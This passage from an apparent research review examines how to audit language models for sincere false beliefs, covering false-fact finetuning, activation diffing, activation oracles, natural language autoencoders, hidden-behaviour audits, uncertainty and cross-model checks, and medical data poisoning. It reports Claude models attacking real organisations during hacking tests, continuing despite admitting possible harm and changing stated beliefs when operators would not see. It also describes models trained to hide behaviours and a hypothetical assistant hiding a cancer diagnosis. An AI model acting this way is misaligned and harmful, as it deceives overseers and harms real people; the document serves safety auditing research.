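In the challenge test, the misaligned Llama model defended 56% of its false claims, and its answers to related questions were consistent with them 82% of the time. One false claim was that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities had been a reasonable decision with no harmful consequences. When challenged, the model repeated this claim almost word for word.

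The 56% is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because it covers all 13 categories. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including everyday facts, whose probe scores had barely moved. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the test measures general rigidity, but the Llama model defended true statements only 35% of the time, which is odd for a rigid model. The models may have learned to repeat provocative claims without believing them, and the probe results are better evidence of a change in belief.

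The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference from role-play. The researchers trained Llama to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, as many as the misaligned model had received. It defended 3.3% of her errors, while the misaligned model defended 45.8% of its own in the same comparison. The lift was 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the misaligned model. This control covers only one character. Its lift is also well above the 0.05 found after shorter role-play training, so longer training may deepen a role somewhat.

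### Asserting a claim without believing it

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that misalignment was greater in models that had kept their true beliefs, although the results above could suggest that it comes from adopting false ones. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts, one at a time. For example, one model learned to answer that the United Kingdom had voted to remain in the European Union.

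They measured how far the truth still outranked the falsehood inside each trained model:

margin = (average probe score of true statements − average probe score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

Suppose statements that Britain voted to leave average 3, statements that it voted to remain average 1, and scores on unrelated prompts have a standard deviation of 2. The margin is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, so the model still favours the truth. If the averages were 1 and 2, the margin would be −0.5, and the model would favour the falsehood. Dividing by the standard deviation makes margins comparable between facts.

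To create the training data, the researchers had the model answer questions under a system prompt, then kept only the questions and answers. In the "instructed-false" version, they told the model to answer incorrectly, on the basis of the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. In the "immersive-false" version, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew the claim was true.

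All the models trained on instructed-false answers asserted the falsehood, but those that still favoured the truth internally became more misaligned on unrelated questions. The margin by which a model favoured the truth correlated with its rate of misaligned answers at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The 0.96 appears to leave out a claim about Pluto, which produced more misalignment than expected from its margin. Correlations from so few facts are also imprecise. Facts the model knew better may have had both larger margins and stranger training answers, and either could explain the extra misalignment.

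Comparing the two versions of the data avoids part of this problem, because both assert the same falsehood. Immersive-false training usually left the margin below zero, and it produced less misalignment than the other version for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second. A model that has come to believe a falsehood can assert it without contradicting itself. But the texts also differed in wording, and an instruction to answer incorrectly may have left its own traces in the answers.

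An earlier experiment by the same team makes the explanation less certain. They trained models on increasingly wrong answers to maths problems, and misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. In multiple-choice questions, the models still preferred the right answers. But as the training answers became more wrong, the truth probe distinguished them from right ones less well. Misalignment therefore rose as the probe's output favoured the truth less, whereas in the experiment with single facts it was highest where the output favoured the truth most. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both patterns as internal inconsistency, since in each case some measure conflicts with what the model asserts. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it fits opposite results from the same kind of probe.

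The findings of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are compatible with those of Sturgeon and colleagues because the two teams measured different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues applied the probe to the fact they had trained the model on, while Sturgeon and colleagues applied it mostly to subjects outside the training data. A model could keep its true belief about the medical advice it learned to give and still change how it represents historical atrocities. Testing this would require making both measurements on the same models.

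The results mean that a general misalignment test is less likely to detect a model that sincerely believes a falsehood than one that only asserts it. Filtering the training data would not have helped either, because two content filters flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset, compared with at least 75% of the answers in datasets of openly harmful advice. A probe comparison is better suited to detecting sincere belief, because the margin changes most in that case, but it works only if the auditor's list already includes the right statement.

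### Reading the difference directly

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can start by comparing the two models' activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over all the texts. Differences caused by particular texts mostly cancel out, leaving what fine-tuning added to the activations on all of them.

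They interpret this average in two ways. First, they decode it into words, much as the Jacobian lens does. For a small model trained on false facts about cake baking, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". Second, they add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes. When the same model was then asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced text resembling a baking manual.

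The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Twenty of the models held planted false facts, and others were emergently misaligned or hid a secret word. With five questions to each pair of models, GPT-5 identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models. Without the activation differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Its answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30% of the models with the differences and on 1% without them.

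For a planted fact, identifying the broad aim means naming the subject, so GPT-5 could earn that grade by reporting that a model had learned about baking, without identifying the wrong oven temperature. The method is therefore good at showing an auditor where to look, but much less reliable at finding the false belief itself.

The method also depends on the training data being narrow. If every document is about cakes, a model can do better in training by leaning towards cakes all the time, and the method detects this constant bias. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web texts, the average grade never rose above 2. The bakers' temperature experiment in the previous section used such a mixture, so its models would probably show much weaker traces. General training as a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. A false belief learned from a few documents in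 a large and varied dataset would be even harder to find this way.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt with placeholder tokens, such as "? ? Is this statement true?", and add recorded activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders:

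h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and the bars denote length. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle adds (6, 8) to h. The added activation always has the same length as h, so the method can also take the difference between two models' activations, even though that difference may be much smaller.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of answering questions about system prompts, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave oracles the differences between original models and versions trained on harmful advice. The oracles scored about 2 out of 5 on average. A score of 2 meant that the oracle named the subject of the training, such as risky finance. Minder and colleagues' method did equally well but needed tuning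 for each model.

Oracles were less successful at recovering particular facts. The researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then recorded activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The fine-tuned models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people. If a model has no reason to hide a belief and the auditor knows what to ask, asking the model directly may work much better than using an oracle.

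An oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because its training does not teach it to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data but found that oracles still often invented details. They recommend asking the same question several times. In a test with secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained.

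Agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that the oracle makes every time. An oracle can also do well by reconstructing the text that produced the activations and answering from that, without detecting anything about what the model believes. If the text asserts a falsehood, such an oracle could describe it correctly whether or not the model believes it.

### Turning activations into text and back

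Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows most of what a model's activations represent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of a model together. One turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training reduces the average of

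|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. If the explanation leaves out something important, the second copy has to guess, and the error rises. The finished autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

One case comes close to a sincere false belief. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a user who had written in English. The explanations indicated that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it began to reply. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They later found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original languages. The explanations helped them find the cause, although they had already noticed the problem from the replies.

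The explanations also include invented details, because a false detail can appear alongside the information that the second copy needs. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens.

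The researchers could measure these errors because they had the text. Nobody has an equivalent record of a model's beliefs, so an invented belief is much harder to spot. One partial check is to edit an explanation, turn it back into an activation, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In one test, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting difference to the model's activations made the model much more likely to give odd numbers. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using.

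### Tests with automated auditors

A tool may reveal useful information without helping an auditor reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or opposing AI regulation. They used either example conversations or synthetic documents to teach the behaviours, then trained the models not to admit to the behaviours. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

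With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the models' internals, by having another language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Adding a tool that uses activations, such as an activation oracle, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models trained on synthetic documents, but made almost no difference on comparable models trained on conversations.

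Some tools produced accurate clues in separate tests but did not help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes used a tool too little, failed to pick out the useful results, or did not turn them into a correct guess. A stronger auditor might do better. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so a successful investigation could include nine wrong guesses and one correct one, and in a real audit someone would have to check all ten.

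Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report better results for natural language autoencoders. Auditors that used them were better at finding the root cause of another model's deliberate misalignment, even without its training data. But the test covered only one model, so it provides much less evidence about how well the autoencoders would work on other models.

Neither test covered sincere false beliefs about the world. The AuditBench models had learned to conceal their behaviour, while a model with a sincere false belief would state it if asked. The auditor would still have to think of the right question and recognise the answer as false.

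### Old errors and true updates

A comparison can find only what changed between the two versions. The table shows what a comparison would reveal about four kinds of claim, assuming the probe measures both models' beliefs correctly.

| Claim | Reference model | Trained model | In fact | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A falsehood from later training | False | True | False | Towards "true" |
| A correct update | False | True | True | Towards "true" |
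| A myth from the original training | True | True | False | None |
| A myth that later training corrected | True | False | False | Towards "false" |

The first two rows look the same because the comparison doesn't show which version is right. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues similarly note that updates contradict a model's existing knowledge whether they are true or false. Suppose an update teaches a model 950 new truths and 50 new falsehoods. A perfect comparison would flag 1,000 claims, 95% of which are correct. The auditor wouldn't have to check everything the model believes, but someone would still have to find the 50 falsehoods among the flagged claims.

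The third row shows the more serious gap. If both versions learned a myth from the same original training data, their scores agree and the auditor can't detect the myth by comparing them. An oracle or autoencoder may not help, because it starts as a copy of the model and may share the myth.

Comparing a model with an earlier reference model could cover more of its training. Minder and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned models with versions from before any chat training, and could still identify what the last stage of training had added. But an earlier version differs from the model in more ways, and a sufficiently early one has no view on the claim. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and dropped eight because the original model had never believed the truth. All eight concerned events after its training data ended.

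A different company's model might not share the myth, but its activations are arranged differently, so an auditor cannot directly subtract one model's activations from the other's. The auditor could avoid this problem by fitting a separate probe to each model and comparing the results on the common scale. But models trained on much of the same public text are likely to share many popular errors, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a claim is true.

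## Confidence scores and checks against outside evidence

If a model and its reference model have learned the same myth, comparing them won't reveal it. An auditor could instead look for signs that the model is unsure of its answer, which takes only one model and no answer key. This works for many errors, but a model that sincerely believes a falsehood has no reason to be unsure of it. Finding such a belief usually takes information from outside the model.

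### Measuring uncertainty

The simplest measure of confidence is token probability, the probability a model gives to the words of its answer. One drawback is that an answer's probability is split among its possible wordings. Another measure is agreement. The tester asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one.

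Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, then calculates

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k. Suppose a tester asks four models for the capital of Australia ten times each. With logarithms to base 2, the results are in bits.

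| Ten answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Canberra 5, Sydney 5 | 50% | 1 |
| Sydney 4, Canberra 2, Melbourne 2, Perth 2 | 40% | 1.92 |
| Sydney 10 | 100% | 0 |

Both measures correctly show that the two models in the middle are unsure. But they give the model that always says Sydney the same scores as the one that always says Canberra, because neither measure depends on which answer is right.

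Errors like the one in the last row are fairly common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations (false answers stated as fact), all ten answers were identical. The paper's remedy is to train models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. This could expose a guess that the model always repeats, but not a firm belief.

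In a larger test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Chance doesn't explain all of these errors, because on 28% of the questions the model was confidently wrong for every student who tested it, even though the students had written their own prompts.

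Some of that confidence came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, the model chose the same content on only 56% of them. Evaluators should therefore reorder the options before treating a confident wrong answer to a multiple-choice question as a belief.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, asked small open models each trivia question six times and kept only the questions a model answered correctly every time. When they asked again under a slightly different prompt, such as one written in the voice of a child with a school project, the models got some of those questions wrong.

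To find out how many of these errors were made with confidence, the researchers used token probability, the probability gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. Many of these recurred under a second prompt, more often than expected by chance. Methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain missed them.

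The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), sorts errors by whether the model is certain and whether it can give the right answer. On one set of questions, the three base models answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly all six times and about 30% incorrectly all six times. Under new prompts, the models got 3% to 14% of the questions they had always answered correctly wrong, and they were certain in 9% to 43% of those errors. For example, when told to be meticulously accurate, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

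The researchers checked their sorting by adding a "truthful" direction to the models' activations, which should correct an error only if the model already encodes the right answer. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models could answer and 5% to 7% on questions they never got right. The difference supports the sorting, although most errors of both kinds remained.

They also compared ways of preventing errors the model made with certainty. Prompts asking the model to reflect did worst, followed by methods based on certainty. Probes trained to recognise wrong answers did better, and a probe trained on extra examples of errors made with certainty did best, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Some methods that failed on these errors had looked good on average, because the model was uncertain when it made most of its errors.

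These errors are more like lapses than sincere false beliefs. A model that names the polar bear six times out of six does not consistently treat the Arctic fox as the right answer. Sincere false beliefs belong in the group that *HACK* sets aside, where the model is certain and never gives the right answer. That group also includes confident guesses about things the model never learned.

### Errors that survive rewording

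Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separate the two kinds of error with a more thorough test. They ask each question in 30 wordings, with several instructions and levels of randomness, none of which adds a hint. If any version produces the right answer, the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. If every version produces a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. Results were stable with about ten wordings. More wordings can only reduce the number of errors that persist across every version, so the measured number is an upper limit.

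The researchers then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models. The correction methods worked far better on inconsistent errors than on persistent ones, which remained the hardest to correct even when the model received outside information. The detection methods were best at flagging answers in which the model had already said it was unsure. A detection method can therefore score well overall but perform poorly on the errors that most resemble sincere beliefs.

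Activations were more informative than outputs for persistent errors. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar for questions based on popular misconceptions. Probes trained on activations from correct and incorrect answers reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models, far better than semantic entropy, though the two methods did equally well on ordinary questions. But training the probes required questions with known answers, and most probes trained on one set of questions did little better than chance on another. Training them on several sets at once improved the results.

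### Checking claims against a reference

A fact-checker compares a model's claims with an outside source, so the model's confidence doesn't affect the result. A typical system splits an answer into separate claims, searches for passages about each one, and has a second model judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If a model writes that cakes bake at 450°F, the search should return recipes that give 350°F.

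Giving the search results to the model under test is a weaker check, because Slocum and colleagues found that models also tend to adopt false claims from misleading searches. The reference must also be independent of the model's training data. If a myth is widespread online, the search may return the same pages the model learned it from.

Structured reference data avoids some of these problems. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". A program can extract the same kind of link from a model's answer and look it up in the graph, without using another language model to judge whether it is true.

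The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team tested this approach in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, by adding medical misinformation written by AI. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The most popular open-source benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. Screening the models' outputs against a biomedical knowledge graph detected harmful content with 91.9% sensitivity.

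This closely matches the problem of sincere false belief, because the poisoned models had learned the misinformation the same way they learned everything else. The knowledge graph could be used to expose it because the attack had changed the training data but not the graph.

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the screen catches, so it doesn't count false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the screen catches 18 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 980 harmless answers, that adds 49 false alarms, and only 18 of the 67 flagged answers are harmful. A link may be missing from the graph because the claim is false or because it is too new.

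### Scoring predictions

Evaluators can test some beliefs without a reference work by checking the predictions that follow from them. A model that believes gravity follows an inverse-cube law will predict the wrong orbits, and telescope observations can reveal the error even if every textbook contains it.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a model gives ten events a probability of 0.9 each and six of them happen, its score is 0.33. If it had given them 0.6, its score would have been 0.24. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

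Ding applied the same formula to agreement, treating the share of matching answers as the probability that the most common answer was right. GPT-4.1 scored 0.42 on the science questions, which is worse than the score from assuming a 50% chance every time.

An average over many predictions shows that a model is overconfident, but not which belief causes the error. To test a particular belief, the evaluator needs predictions whose outcomes depend on whether it is true. Such predictions may take years to resolve, and they can also fail because of other mistaken assumptions.

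### Asking a second model

A second model is cheaper than a reference work and covers almost any subject. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprised a second model is by the first one's answer:

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(t))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and p(t) is the probability that the second model gives to token t. If the second model gives the tokens of a two-token answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10. In one example, Llama 3 8B confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The right year is 1941, and Qwen2.5 7B gives "1942" a low probability, so the score is high.

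On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be more capable than the first, as long as it was different. On a set of trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better signal.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the most confident answers, the 5% on which models were most consistent with themselves, different models disagreed more when the answer was wrong. A second model can therefore expose some errors that repeated sampling misses, but only errors it does not share.

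### Errors that models share

Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, and a second model gives the same wrong answer to 60 of them. The models disagree on the other 40, so comparing their answers can expose at most those 40 errors. Finding them still requires someone to investigate each disagreement and reach the right conclusion.

Now suppose the second model also makes 100 errors, and the 40 it doesn't share are on questions the first model gets right. The models disagree on 80 questions, and the first model is wrong on half of them. They agree on the other 920, including the 60 shared errors. When the models agree, the chance that their answer is wrong is 6.5%, only slightly lower than the 10% error rate of either model alone.

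Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for judging whether claims are true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

of the false claims. With both rates at 10%, unrelated errors (ρ = 0) would coincide on 1% of claims, and disagreement would expose nine-tenths of each model's errors. A correlation of 0.56 raises the overlap to 6%, as in the example above.

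The measured figures are close to that example. The researchers fitted truth probes to 15 open models and compared the probes in pairs. On average, disagreement exposed 39% of the more accurate probe's errors with one kind of probe and 43% with another. The probes shared fewer errors than the models' written answers. Pairs of probes both accepted the same false claim about 9% of the time, compared with 13% for pairs of written answers. This was because the probes were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated.

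Choosing models from different families helped very little. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

Other recent measurements use different definitions, so they are not directly comparable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This 60% leaves out questions that the second model gets right. If the second model were wrong on half of the first model's errors and chose the same wrong option on 60% of those, it would share only 30% of the first model's errors. More worryingly, more accurate models made more similar errors,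 even when they came from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

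In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7%. Voting cannot produce the right answer in these cases, although the models may still disagree if they give different wrong answers. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong.

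A second model is probably better at catching a model's lapses than its misconceptions. In *HACK*, two models' errors on questions they both knew the answers to had little overlap (0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical). A misconception common in training data is more likely to appear in both models.

Researchers can prove that models share some errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Suppose two models share errors on 10 of 100 pairs and both accept both claims in 6 of those 10. A person could be certain of those 6 errors without knowing which claim in each pair is false.

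If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one on the other 4 pairs, their verdicts look exactly like agreement on the truth. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, no statistic based only on the models' verdicts can reveal how many such errors there are, because swapping which claim is true changes nothing the auditor sees. Checks of a single model's internal coherence have the same limit.

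### Tracing a belief to its training data

Once an outside check has exposed a false belief, finding its source in the training data can help a developer correct it. The developer can search the data for passages that state the claim, or estimate each document's influence, which is how much the model's confidence in the claim would change if that document had been left out. Measuring influence exactly would require retraining the model once for each document, with that document removed, so developers approximate it.

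The source of a false claim can show what kind of correction is needed. If the claim comes from one fabricated article copied across many websites, the developer can remove the copies and check the article's other claims. If no document states the claim, the model may have inferred it from other data or guessed, and adding correct information may help more than removing data. Half-translated training data had a similarly indirect effect when it led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to reply in Russian.

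Searching for a source can be hard, because 0.001% of a trillion-token dataset is 10 million tokens, which might be spread over thousands of pages. NYU Langone describes how an attacker could also hide fake articles in a web page's code, where readers wouldn't see them. One of the team's examples was an invented study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia.

Removing the documents doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The developer has to retrain the model or train it further on correct information, then use tasks that depend on the belief to test whether it has changed. Labelling the documents as false instead of removing them may not be enough, as Slocum and colleagues found for plausible claims.

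Finding the source of a model's belief also doesn't prove the belief false, because true beliefs come from training documents too, and an unreliable website can be right. The developer still needs other evidence that the claim is false.

### When no reference exists

The checks that need the least compute are the most likely to miss a sincere false belief. Token probabilities take almost no compute beyond generating the answer, and Gorbett and Jana's score needs only one pass through a second model. Methods that generate more text, such as semantic entropy, can be more accurate but need 10 to 100 times as much compute per question. None of these methods can expose an error that the model makes every time and the second model shares.

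If no reference exists, someone has to create one by running an experiment, asking experts or waiting for an outcome. An experiment may take years, experts may share the model's error, and questions of value may have no agreed answer.

Even when experts can settle each question, checking every answer can take hundreds of hours. In the earlier example, two models agree on 920 answers, 60 of which are wrong. If an expert needs half an hour per answer, finding all 60 errors takes 460 hours. Checking a random 200 answers takes 100 hours and should turn up about 13 errors. That is enough to estimate that roughly 4% to 11% of the agreed answers are wrong, but about 47 errors would remain in the 720 unchecked answers.

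## Mistaken beliefs about what counts as harm

Judging whether an action is harmful involves both beliefs about the facts and a view of what matters. Outside evidence therefore cannot settle the question as simply as it can show that a date or an oven temperature is wrong. A model can be wrong about either the facts or what matters and sincerely believe that it is doing no harm.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant answers patients' questions about their test results. A scan shows that a patient has a treatable cancer, but when she asks about it, the assistant tells her the scan is clear. The assistant is lying, but it may sincerely believe that hiding a diagnosis protects patients.

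### Three errors behind one judgment

The assistant may be relying on a false factual premise, such as that patients who learn they have cancer lose hope and die sooner. If that were true, hiding the diagnosis would be easier to defend.

Or the assistant may have the facts right but classify the case wrongly. It knows that delaying treatment will damage the patient's health and accepts that it must not deceive patients, but it regards a reassuring answer as tact rather than deception.

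The assistant could also have the facts right and agree that it is deceiving her, but wrongly give far more weight to sparing her distress than to her right to decide on her own treatment.

Each error can lead to the same answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose hiding the diagnosis spares the patient 6 units of distress, reduces her health by 3 units, and wrongs her by 5 units because it deceives her. The assistant hides the diagnosis if the total is above zero.

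| Assistant | Distress spared | Health lost | Deception | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 6 | −3 | −5 | −2 | Tells her |
| False premise | 6 | 0 | −5 | +1 | Hides it |
| Wrong classification | 6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | Hides it |
| Wrong weighting | 6 | −3 | −1 | +2 | Hides it |

Nobody could really measure these things on one scale, but the example shows which test would expose each error. If a tester gives good evidence about how delay affects cancer patients to the assistant with the false premise, its total falls from +1 to −2 and it should tell the truth. The same evidence makes no difference to the other two assistants, which already have the facts right.

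To check for the wrong classification, the tester can ask about a similar case in another setting. The assistant would presumably call it deception if a mechanic told a customer that her faulty brakes were fine. Once the tester points out that the assistant's own answer is the same kind of statement, the assistant should add the missing −5 to its total.

The assistant with the wrong weighting will accept both corrections and still hide the diagnosis. The tester can expose its error by keeping the facts and the classification fixed and varying the distress at stake. The assistant without an error tells the truth whenever the distress is below 8 (3 + 5), and the one with the wrong weighting only when it is below 4 (3 + 1). The tester can infer from the point at which an assistant switches how much weight it gives to deceiving someone, but not whether that weight is wrong.

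An assistant can also make two errors at once. With both the false premise and the wrong classification, its total is +6. Correcting only the premise lowers the total to +3, and correcting only the classification lowers it to +1, so the assistant still hides the diagnosis in both cases. A tester who tried one correction at a time might wrongly conclude that neither error was present.

These tests assume that the assistant's stated reason is its real one. If the assistant responds to every correction with a new reason for the same conclusion, its first reason probably did not produce that conclusion.

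### Real systems mistaken for simulations

In 2026, several Claude models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks largely to the models' apparent belief that their targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, acknowledging that the model's own statements were not enough evidence for such confident conclusions about its beliefs.

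In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. To find out whether the model could recognise evidence that they were real, Anthropic showed each output from the session to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in its reasoning.

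Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the prompt had given Mythos 5 grounds to expect a simulation and the separate instances did not see that prompt. But a strong expectation should give way to enough evidence. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is four times as likely if the system is real. After four independent pieces, the odds of a simulation are 99 to 256, so the model should put the chance that the system is real at about 72%. Actual evidence is not independent, since a good simulation would imitate many features at once. Even so, Mythos 5's answers moved in the wrong direction. When Anthropic paused the session at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers near the point where it committed to its plan, and in about 15% later.

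The stated belief also depended on who would read the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see. In some cases, it admitted a small chance of real harm, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it switched to expressing certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

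Anthropic also looked for doubts in the model's activations, partly with the natural language autoencoders described earlier. The model called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and 44 of these also had an internal signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the autoencoders can produce made-up details. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

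The test for a false premise is to correct it and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic replayed the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The model then said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It stopped following the original plan only when told outright that the system was on the public internet.

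Mythos 5 was willing to act as long as it wasn't certain that it would harm real people, which suggests that it weighed the risk wrongly as well as relying on a false premise. A model that sincerely believes there is a 10% chance its actions will seriously harm real people, and carries on, is giving that risk too little weight.

In another of the incidents, an internal research model came closer to a sincere factual error. It spent about 50,000 tokens trying to find out whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Some of the evidence pointed that way, but the model was biased toward that conclusion. It labelled 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for a separate instance that saw each piece alone.

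This model's behaviour depended heavily on the premise that the system was simulated. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It stopped every time when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the system was real, and never when they inserted one that it was simulated. It also gave up the task in every replay where the instructions offered a way to quit without penalty soon after its assigned target had shut down. A model indifferent to harm would have had less reason to quit.

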